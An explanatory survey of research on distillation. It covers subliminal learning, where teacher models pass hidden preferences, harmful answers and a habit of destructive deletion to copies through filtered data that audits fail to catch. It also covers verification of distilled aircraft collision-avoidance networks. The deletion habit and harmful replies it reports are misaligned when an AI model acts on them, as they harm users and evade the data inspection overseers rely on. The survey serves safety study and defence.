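A copy trained on its teacher's number sequences named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The teacher and copy were both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. Number sequences from a teacher with harmful tendencies produced a copy that gave harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from one copy's reply to a user who had had enough of their husband.

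*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a replication with models that anyone can download. The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. A copy trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen copies became less likely to name some of their teachers' favourite animals, including the elephant and the dog.

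Inspecting the data would not have revealed the preference. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish sequences written by a teacher model that preferred pandas from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the teacher's about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### A habit of deleting things

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a copy can inherit a dangerous habit, rather than a harmless trait such as a favourite animal. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. They then had the teacher write 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files. They discarded every plan that used a word like "delete" or "wipe" or named a destructive tool, and trained a copy on the rest. Finally, they gave the copy ambiguous tasks in a simulated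 computer system where its commands took effect.

| Model | Runs in which the first real action was destructive | Runs that ended with something irreversibly destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no extra training | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Copy of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Copy of a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, with reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
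| Copy of the deletion-prone teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The third row is the best comparison, because that teacher learned to write the same kind of short plan but not to delete things. By that comparison, the inherited habit accounts for about 23 percentage points of the destruction. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in a simpler test, where the models only proposed an action, three training runs of the same experiment gave rates of 9%, 38% and 60%.

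A second language model audited the filtered plans from all three runs and flagged only one. Removing that plan didn't reduce the effect. Dang and colleagues could not find what passed on the habit. One possible cause is the filter, which removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the selection of remaining tasks may itself have contained a signal. However, the effect persisted in larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans.

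### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and copy started from the same base model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. If the two share a starting point, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their content, moves the copy's parameters towards the teacher's.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give a more specific explanation. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, a *steering vector*, to the activations can push the model's behaviour in a particular direction. Blank and colleagues calculated the vector for a trait as

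v = average over prompts x of [h(trait instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x)]

where h is the model's activations. They then ran several tests:

- When they removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the copy acquired almost none of the trait.
- When they removed the instruction and added v instead, the numbers still passed on the trait.
- Fine-tuning gave the copy a vector of its own that pointed in nearly the same direction as v. Undoing this change removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour, but not all of it.

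This would explain why it matters whether the copy and the teacher share a base model. A vector that means "owls" in one model also shifts that model's choice of numbers in ways unrelated to owls. A copy of the same model can reproduce those shifts by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. A different model represents owls differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't push it toward owls. When Blank and colleagues tested vectors from the model OLMo on number sequences written by Qwen, the vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the sequences.

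The training method also matters. Most of these experiments used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small correction to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, and Blank and colleagues both found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole network. The effect also depended on the standard instructions given to the copy. In one setting, a Qwen copy named the wolf in 50% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, and in 13% when given none.

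This makes subliminal learning look fragile, but it doesn't show that other training methods are safe. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company knows whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) changed which part of the copy they trained and produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it. They also cite evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. Dang and colleagues saw a possible case, from a Llama teacher to a Qwen copy, but the increase was small, one of three runs showed a decrease, and they had no matching control.

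### Recovering an unknown trait

Someone who suspects that a teacher loves owls can ask the copy about owls, but a trait that nobody has thought of is harder to find. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for finding such traits. The method assumes that a hidden trait affects everything the teacher writes to about the same degree, while a useful skill matters more for some tasks than for others.

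1. Have the teacher produce several datasets on different tasks.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and record how its internal numbers change.
3. Average the changes. Anything specific to one task largely cancels out, but the average may still consist mostly of useful skills.
4. Measure how much the changes vary between datasets, and scale down the directions that vary most.

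In a made-up example with three datasets, the scaling works like this:

| | Change from dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden trait | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Useful skill | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10.7 | 0.56 |

The skill's component of the average is six times as large as the trait's, but after the division the result points almost entirely in the trait's direction. Egan and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with ten tasks and a range of favourite animals. Subtracting the recovered direction from a copy removed the preference with little effect on the task. Changing the copy by a large multiple of the same direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so the developer can identify the trait.

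The method always returns some direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure. They have tested it only on animal preferences in one model, not on traits that appear only under particular conditions.

Hu and colleagues instead use the data to search for the instruction that would make the base model most likely to write the teacher's numbers. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered instruction named the right animal. The method suits teachers that got their trait from an instruction, as those in the experiment did.

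### When a copy learns its teacher's errors

Most teachers also make ordinary mistakes. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied which of these mistakes pass to a copy in on-policy distillation, where the copy writes the text and the teacher corrects it. They trained teachers to stop eight-item lists after the seventh item in about a fifth of their answers. The copies almost never made this mistake at the start of distillation.

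How much the copies' error rate rose depended on the form of the correction. Training with *forward KL*, in which the copy learns to imitate what the teacher would have written at each point, raised the error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points in 42 training steps. With *reverse KL*, in which the teacher scores what the copy wrote, it rose by less than 0.05 percentage points.

Suppose the teacher makes the mistake with probability q and the copy with probability p. In a simplified model, the push towards the mistake is proportional to

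forward KL: q − p

reverse KL: p(1 − p) × [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

The reverse-KL correction is multiplied by p, the copy's probability of making the mistake, so it is tiny when the copy hardly ever makes it. When the teacher's probability q is 0.2 and p is 0.0007, the forward-KL correction is about 50 times as strong. Li and colleagues tested this by enlarging the reverse-KL correction to the size of the forward one, only at the point where the list could end early. The copies then learned the mistake, though the formula did not predict how quickly.

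Training with reverse KL may only delay the copy from learning the teacher's mistake. With five times as much training, three of eight Qwen copies learned it. A copy that already made the mistake in about 0.1% of answers could reach at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 training steps. The standard check also missed the mistake on Qwen, because it looks only at the model's most likely answer and the mistake appears only when answers are sampled at random.

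VIPER trains its trees on the teacher's own choice of action, as forward KL does, so a tree probably gets no such delay. But a tree with one action at each end point has to choose the teacher's most common action there. If the teacher takes a bad action in a random fifth of similar states, the tree should not copy it. If the teacher always takes the bad action in one recognisable region, the tree can use a question to separate that region and learn the mistake. VIPER's weights could make this worse if the teacher wrongly rates the bad action as important. These are inferences from how the algorithm works, and Li and colleagues tested only language models.

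### What a fresh start leaves behind

Copying can also remove a fault. Developers sometimes train a language model to stop using a dangerous ability, but this tends to suppress the ability without erasing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a small model on English and Korean and then suppressed its Korean. When they distilled this model into a new, randomly initialized network, the network learned English but little Korean. It was also much slower to relearn Korean than the suppressed model.

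Another of their experiments shows how much the starting point matters. They trained two networks, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random numbers, to imitate a teacher that had never seen Korean. Both ended up matching the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, so a test of outputs alone couldn't have told them apart. But when fine-tuned on Korean, the network that started from the bilingual model quickly recovered the language, and the other did not.

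The teacher's faults have to be suppressed before distillation, because the copy will learn any behaviour the teacher still shows in the training data. Research cited by Li and colleagues shows that deliberately planted behaviour can also survive distillation.

A decision tree is also built from scratch. It has no activations to steer and shares no parameters with its teacher, so the mechanism behind subliminal learning should not apply to it. It can learn only from the recorded states and actions. This argument is strong, but it remains an inference because none of the experiments above used a tree or a program as the copy. It also doesn't cover a program that a language model writes directly, since the model then chooses every line.

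### Simple copies and smaller copies

A simple copy has less room for unwanted behaviour. Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong tree, for example, had 15 questions and 16 end points before its repair. It might need four more questions to behave badly only when four unusual conditions held together, and anyone reading the tree could see those questions. This argument weakens as trees grow, and nobody in these studies measured how the number of inherited faults changes with size.

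There is better evidence that people can find faults by reading a model. Marton and colleagues read one of their trees and found that it was only following walls, although they had trained it without a teacher. Kohler and colleagues turned distilled trees into short Python programs and report that people could read and edit them to correct misaligned behaviour in Atari games. But they think VIPER's trees have too many rules to be interpretable. A developer who accepts a tree with thousands of questions to preserve performance mostly loses the ability to find faults by reading it, even if a solver can still check it.

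A copy that is merely a smaller neural network has neither advantage. Dang and colleagues distilled their deletion-prone teacher, with 8 billion parameters, into a related model with 3 billion. The smaller copy destroyed something in 41% of runs, compared with 25% for the same small model without the training. Even 3 billion parameters are far too many for anyone to read.

### Faults outside the specification

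A proof rules out the faults named in its specification, wherever they came from. If a solver proves that a tree never lets the pole fall under the stated conditions, that holds even if the teacher was careless or malicious, so the developer doesn't need to check whether the tree inherited that fault.

The proof rules out only violations of the property that the developer chose, and an inherited habit may not violate that property. When the instructions explicitly forbade destroying something, Dang and colleagues' copies destroyed it anyway in at most 3% of trials in nearly every configuration. Even if a developer trained a copy that always obeyed such prohibitions, and proved it, the copy could still delete files whenever the instructions were ambiguous, a habit it inherited from the teacher.

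The environment model can hide a fault in the same way. Suppose a developer proves that a Pong policy never loses, using a model where the opponent always follows the ball. A policy that relies on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball might pass, and the proof would be correct. If the developer changed the model so that the opponent could be anywhere, the solver could find a counterexample where the paddle and the ball are far apart. But someone would first have to suspect that the policy relies on the paddle.

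Studying the teacher is therefore useful even if nobody intends to deploy it. If a developer hides the opponent and the network misses the ball, the developer learns which assumption to remove from the proof. Dang and colleagues similarly recommend testing both teacher and copy on ambiguous tasks rather than relying on inspection of the training data.

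## What a proof covers: aircraft collision avoidance

A verifier can prove or disprove every property its users specify and still miss a dangerous fault, because they may have specified the wrong properties or assumed the wrong environment. This happened with an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have proved many properties of the prototype's neural networks, which became a standard test for verifiers, but the networks can still steer an aircraft into the path of another.

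Here the teacher is a large table, and the copies are neural networks that the developers made to save memory. The copies turned out to be harder to check than the table.

### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems intended to replace the one that large airliners carry today. Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

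*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the prototype's table, which scores each of the five advisories for 120 million combinations of the seven quantities. The scores reflect both the risk of collision and the nuisance of needless alerts, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers reduced it by a factor of 180. To run on existing certified aircraft computers, it would have to be smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

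Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave advisories that differed from the table's in more than 6% of states. A 2.4-megabyte neural network reduced this to 2%, but it took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They therefore split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and vertical timing.

At first, the small networks led to about 25% more near collisions in simulation than the table. One cause was the table's penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, which made the table's scores jump suddenly. Neural networks represent smooth functions more easily than jumps, so Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and applied it afterwards with a formula. After this and one other change to the training, the networks had 1,451 near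 collisions in 10 million simulated encounters, compared with 1,472 for the table, a difference that could be due to chance. The networks did better than the table in some encounters, which Julian and colleagues attribute to the networks' smoother response between the table's entries.

### Proofs about single advisories

Anyone with the lookup table can check a property of a single advisory by going through the entries. A network also accepts every value between those entries, so its inputs can't be checked one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduces a verifier for networks, which the VIPER paper later compared with its Pong tree. *Reluplex* uses the verifier to check ten properties of the 45 networks. The table below lists six of the properties.

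| Property | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
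| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network tested |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

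Katz and colleagues considered the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, since the verifier had found a situation in which the network contradicted the table. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain that network.

Property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computing, although the best verifiers in VNN-COMP now solve these problems far faster. Reluplex also rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues did not rule out wrong answers caused by rounding errors.

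All ten are open-loop properties, and even a flawless proof of them would do little to show that the aircraft avoid collisions. In property 3, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying towards it at 960 or more. The two will meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the drone sideways by about 22 feet, but any pass within 500 feet counts as a near collision. If the aircraft are at the same height, the proof guarantees that the networks will advise a turn when it is already too late for one to help. It doesn't cover what they advise 20 seconds earlier, when a turn could have worked.

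Property 5 applies when the intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away at the same height, which already counts as a near collision. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) describes the properties as a sanity check. Katz and colleagues hoped later work would show whether following the advisories prevents collisions.

### Searching backwards from a collision

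Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to produce that closed-loop proof. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory immediately, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. A proof under these assumptions would have limited value, but a failure under them is more serious, because a collision avoidance system should work at least in ideal conditions.

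Their method starts from collisions and works back:

1. List every state that counts as a near collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. Divide these states into small groups by position, speed, heading and last advisory.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The calculation is exact because the drone turns at a constant rate between advisories.
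3. Round the earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each one. Keep only those in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If the search reaches a state in which the intruder is still out of range, more than 60,760 feet away, it has found an encounter that begins normally and ends in a near collision. If every branch dies out, no such encounter exists.
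5. Replay any failure on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, use a finer grid and search again.

The search only runs the networks, without analyzing which neurons are on or off. It therefore works for a network of any design, as long as the state has few enough dimensions to keep the grid manageable.

Bak and Tran began with a coarse grid that divided the near collisions into about 1.27 million groups. The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks failed too. The table describes four of the published failures.

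| Drone's speed | Intruder's speed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the slow drone did not get clear |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The drone was already clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back |
| 964.1 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The networks kept the drone turning right in the last few seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the intruder |
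| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The networks switched from "weak left" to "strong right" shortly before the near collision |

The second failure is the most worrying. Judging by their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight. After almost a minute of right turns, they were about 250 feet apart. Bak and Tran point out that developers often judge these systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause near collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

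### A proof at high speed

Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with drone speeds limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound. They rounded positions to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. After 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases, no branches of the search remained. This proves the closed-loop system safe at these speeds for encounters of any length, but only for networks that receive rounded inputs.

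At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded version was unsafe. Refining the grid revealed a failure of the original networks too, the one at 964.1 feet per second in the table. That failure begins with the two aircraft 75 seconds from reaching the same height.

Bak and Tran also tested how well ordinary simulation would have found failures. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, each the size of Julian and colleagues' first evaluation. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, each batch contained 17 failures on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When their relative height was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million. A developer who ran one batch with changing relative height would have had about a 93% chance of seeing no failures.

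Random testing also gave a misleading picture of which encounters are dangerous. In 150 million simulations of level flight, every failure occurred with the drone flying at 452 feet per second or slower. The backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

### Whether the table fails too

Nobody has shown that the table avoids these failures, so the copying may not have caused them. Bak and Tran tested only the networks. Outsiders would have had trouble testing the table, since its owners told Jia and Rinard that regulatory reasons prevented them from releasing the training data.

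The clearest evidence of a copying error is the failure of property 8, where Katz and colleagues could compare the network's advisory with the table's. The fourth failure that Bak and Tran list may be another copying error. The networks changed their advisory just as the intruder passed directly behind the drone, where the number for its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The network's input then changes as much as it can, although the real situation hardly changes. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure. In a table, the entries for −180 and 180 degrees describe the same situation and should have the same scores.

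The first failure may be due more to the original design. Bak and Tran suggest that the system needs a longer range to advise a turn sooner. The networks got their range from the table, so the table could not have advised a turn any earlier, although it might have advised turning the other way.

In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the table also allowed near collisions, at about the same rate as the networks. But those simulations included sensor noise and a wide variety of encounters, so they don't show whether the table would fail with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

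More recently, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with later tables for ACAS Xu. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the advisory was no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it was a turn. Some of this disagreement may reflect changes to the tables, since the later ones are larger than the prototype's and the networks were not trained on them.

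Anyone who has the original table could settle the question by running the backward search on it. The search requires only a controller that gives an advisory for each rounded state, which the table does.

### Safety Nets

Copying errors can be removed at known points even if nobody knows which of them are dangerous. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, study a method that combines a network with a small table of corrections:

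1. Train the network on every grid point in the original table. There is no separate test set, because the aim is to memorise the table.
2. Run the network on every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store each point where the two disagree, along with the table's advisory.
4. In flight, round the current state to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the store, use the stored advisory. Otherwise, use the network's.

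The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point by construction. A less accurate network just needs more stored corrections. This agreement appeals to aviation regulators, who want evidence about the whole operating range, not just a sample.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, and VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) created these simplified open-source systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* because parts of ACAS X were not public.

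| System | Grid points | Points where the networks agree with the table | Size of networks | Size of stored corrections | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HorizontalCAS | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need. This comparison overstates the savings, because the 4 GiB table is for a much larger system and also stores a score for every advisory. At one byte per advisory, a plain list of advisories for every grid point would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, each less than the corresponding Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would reduce the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB. They also warn that the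 full systems have far more states and would need considerably larger Safety Nets.

Discarding the scores has a drawback too. Julian and colleagues' system uses them to weigh several possible positions when its sensor readings are uncertain, and to combine the advice for several intruders. A system that stores only the best advisory for each state can't do either in the same way.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In HorizontalCAS, grid values for the intruder's bearing are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 50,000 feet, a 4.5-degree error puts the intruder nearly 4,000 feet to one side of its true position. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that avoided this problem by proving agreement throughout the boxes between grid points, but only for aircraft at the same height and at one fixed pair of speeds.

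Even perfect agreement with the table would not prove the system safe. If the table would turn a drone back into an intruder's path, a Safety Net guarantees that the drone makes that turn. The stored corrections only ensure that the advisory matches the table's, while a runtime monitor would check whether the aircraft can still stay safe.

### An exact copy without a network

Boniol and colleagues avoid copying errors by converting each table into a *binary decision diagram* instead of a network. The diagram finds an output by checking the binary digits of the inputs one at a time. It resembles a decision tree, except that branches which continue in the same way are merged. Its size depends heavily on the order in which the digits are checked. In one case, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

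The five tables take up 944 megabytes each. The five diagrams take up about 12 megabytes in total, which is small enough for existing aircraft computers, and they give the same advisory as the tables in every state on the grid. A developer could therefore have a compact copy that is both exact and easy to check. Julian and colleagues' trees did much worse, but they had to estimate the scores as well as the best advisory. The diagrams, like Safety Nets, leave the scores out, and Boniol and colleagues say this is why the diagrams can handle only one intruder.

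### Where each proof stops

All these guarantees depend on four choices: the property, the model of the environment, how the system rounds its inputs, and the range of situations covered.

| Work | Property | Environment | Inputs | Operating range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Katz and colleagues | Ten rules about single advisories | None | Any value in the stated range | A separate range for each rule |
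| Bak and Tran | No near collision | Ideal flight, intruder flies straight | Rounded | Drone at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | No near collision | Can include sensor errors and pilot delay | Any value in the stated range | One pair of speeds, 200 and 185 ft/s |
| Christensen and colleagues, HorizontalCAS | Same advisory as the table | None | Rounded | Both aircraft at 200 ft/s |

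Even experts may disagree about which property is right. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties against the later tables and found that some were false. For example, if the previous advisory was a right turn, the tables do not always advise "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues had tested that property only when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the tables satisfy it in that case. Either the tables are wrong after a right-turn advisory, or the property is a poor rule there. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the written properties should count as the true specification.

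An open-loop property can establish closed-loop safety if it is chosen for that purpose. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on an earlier proof about which manoeuvres are safe. The verifier then only has to show that the network's choices stay within that safe set. It doesn't need to follow the aircraft through time, and the result has no time limit. The earlier proof is the harder part, and it depends on its own model of how aircraft move.

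**Environment.** Bak and Tran's model checks for a near collision only once per second. Two aircraft approaching at 2,400 feet per second can enter and leave the 500-foot circle in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the proof to cover the time between checks. Covering an intruder that turns is harder, because no system can protect a slow drone from a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. A proof would have to assume some limit on how the intruder behaves.

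**Input rounding.** Developers can close the gap between the rounded version and the original by deploying the rounded version. Jia and Rinard recommend this for networks with few inputs. They added a rounding step to two networks they had trained on a similar system, which left 860,672 possible inputs. Running the larger network on all of them took 0.87 seconds, and the outputs can be used to check any number of open-loop properties. An established verifier needed 171 seconds to check one property of the same network without rounding. If developers run the check on the software that will fly, it also covers any errors in that software's arithmetic.

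Rounding inputs to the nearest grid point makes the response less smooth, and Julian and colleagues thought smoothness had helped their networks outperform the table. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because the original table also used the nearest grid point and worked well in simulation.

**Operating range.** A proof may hold only in conditions that the aircraft rarely meets. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for HorizontalCAS allows for realistic errors but covers only one pair of speeds. According to Bak and Tran, it took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's own proof covers every intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second, but it assumes that the intruder starts out of range, so it doesn't apply if the sensors first detect the intruder at close range. It also assumes that the drone flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. According to Christensen and colleagues, the published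 standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds only up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, so nearly all the drone speeds in Bak and Tran's proof are above the standard's limit.

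## How to argue about the model that is deployed

Bak and Tran's proof for high-speed flight doesn't cover an aircraft whose networks receive unrounded readings, because its controller is slightly different. Distillation always creates this problem, because it leaves the developer with at least two models, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

| Evidence | What follows about the copy | What follows about the teacher |
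| --- | --- | --- |
| A proof about the copy | The property holds if the environment model is right | Nothing |
| A million runs of the teacher without a failure | Nothing certain | Failures are rare in the tested conditions |
| The two agree in 99.9% of sampled states | Nothing certain | Nothing certain |
| A proof that their outputs differ by at most ε everywhere in a region | It meets any limit there that the teacher meets by more than ε | It meets any limit there that the copy meets by more than ε |
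| A proof that their outputs are identical | Every property proved of the teacher's outputs | Every property proved of the copy's outputs |

A teacher's good record is still a reason to expect a good copy. But the toy Pong tree lost from a position where its teacher didn't, so the record can't replace evidence about the copy.

A copy can also give the same answers as its teacher but differ in ways that matter to the rest of the system. For example, a medical system might use a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, to decide when to pass a case to a doctor. In *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2024) distilled BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, into much smaller copies for six language tasks. The copies kept the teacher's confidence on three tasks, but on the other three the typical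 difference was more than 0.05 until Vengertsev and Sherman retuned the training.

On one of those three tasks, the overall spread of confidence looked much the same in both models, and the problem showed up only when Vengertsev and Sherman compared the two on each input. Their measure averages the differences (as a root mean square) over training examples on which the models chose the same answer, so a copy could pass even if its confidence was off by 0.25 on 4% of them. A developer who set the threshold for calling the doctor by testing the teacher would have to set it again for the copy.

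### The transfer rule

Suppose two models, f and g, each output a number, and the developer has proved that the numbers differ by at most ε for every input x in some region. Suppose also that g always exceeds a required level c by at least a margin m in that region. Then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ c + m − ε

If m is larger than ε, f exceeds c as well.

For example, a vehicle might have to brake at 2 metres per second squared or more whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres. A developer proves that the copy always brakes at 2.3 or more in that situation, and that the teacher's braking never differs from the copy's by more than 0.2. The teacher therefore brakes at 2.1 or more. If the copy's minimum were only 2.1, the teacher's could be as low as 1.9, and this argument wouldn't show whether the teacher was safe.

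The rule works in either direction between copy and teacher, but ε has to bound their difference on every input in the region. An average difference or the largest difference in a sample is not enough.

### Choices between actions

Many policies don't output a force. They compute a score for each action and take the action with the highest score. Two sets of scores can be very close and still lead to opposite actions:

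| | Score for pushing left | Score for pushing right | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | 0.52 | 0.48 | Left |
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.51 | Right |

The two models' scores for each action differ by only 0.03, but the models push in opposite directions, so if each push has a force of 10 newtons, the forces differ by 20 newtons. Let ε be the most that any score can differ between the models. To be sure that both models choose the same action, the developer needs the copy's best score to lead its second-best by more than 2ε, because the best score can be ε lower in the original while the other is ε higher. Here the lead is 0.04, which is less than the 0.06 needed to guarantee agreement.

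No bound above zero removes this problem completely. If the scores vary smoothly and the copy pushes left in some states and right in others, there are states in between where the two scores are arbitrarily close. The developer can shrink this strip of doubtful states by reducing ε, but has to handle the rest another way, for instance by proving that either push is safe there. Chang and colleagues give this as a reason why controllers with discrete actions are particularly hard to verify, since a small error in the analysis can lead to a completely different action.

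### Long runs

Small differences can also build up over time. Suppose the copy and the teacher start in the same state, and let e_t be the distance between their states after t steps. Two things can push the runs apart at the next step. The teacher may act differently from the copy in the same state, which moves the next state by at most Bε, where B measures how strongly an action affects the state. The existing gap may also grow, by a factor of at most L when the copy is in control. So

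e_{t+1} ≤ L × e_t + Bε

The table shows the largest possible gap when Bε is 0.001.

| L | After 10 steps | After 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1.05 | 0.013 | 346 |

If the controlled system shrinks differences between states, as a well-damped one does, a bound on single actions is enough for a run of any length. If differences grow by even 5% per step, the bound is useful over ten steps but not over 200. An ordinary decision tree is also worse, because two states on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close and still get different actions, so L has no finite value there.

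### Exact conversion

These difficulties disappear if ε is zero. The converted trees of Chang and colleagues give exactly the same action as the network for every input. The conversion goes like this:

1. Start with all possible states in one set. Find a neuron that is off for some of them and on for others, and split the set at the point where it switches.
2. Do the same with each part until every neuron is either always on or always off within it. The network's scores are then simple linear formulas in that part.
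3. If different actions win in different places within a part, split it again where their scores are equal.
4. When a single action wins throughout a part, make that part an end point of the tree.

Before each split, the program checks that both sides contain at least one state, so it never builds branches that no state could reach. This keeps the tree much smaller than one that splits on every neuron. Chang and colleagues converted each of their test networks in under a minute.

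In the mountain car task, a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. The first method tried was to verify the whole run at once. Within the limit of 60,000 seconds, it could handle runs of up to 38 steps for a network with a single hidden neuron and up to 64 for the equivalent tree. Working forward one or two steps at a time extended this to 200 steps, and the trees were up to 21 times as fast to verify as the networks.

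The worst-case size of the tree is the main obstacle to using this on larger networks. For a network with n inputs, each hidden layer of width w multiplies the bound by about wⁿ/n!. With cart-pole's four inputs, doubling the width makes the bound 16 times as large for one hidden layer and 256 times as large for two. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula gives a bound of roughly 10⁴⁰ nodes. The actual tree might be far smaller, but this isn't guaranteed.

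### A proved bound on the difference

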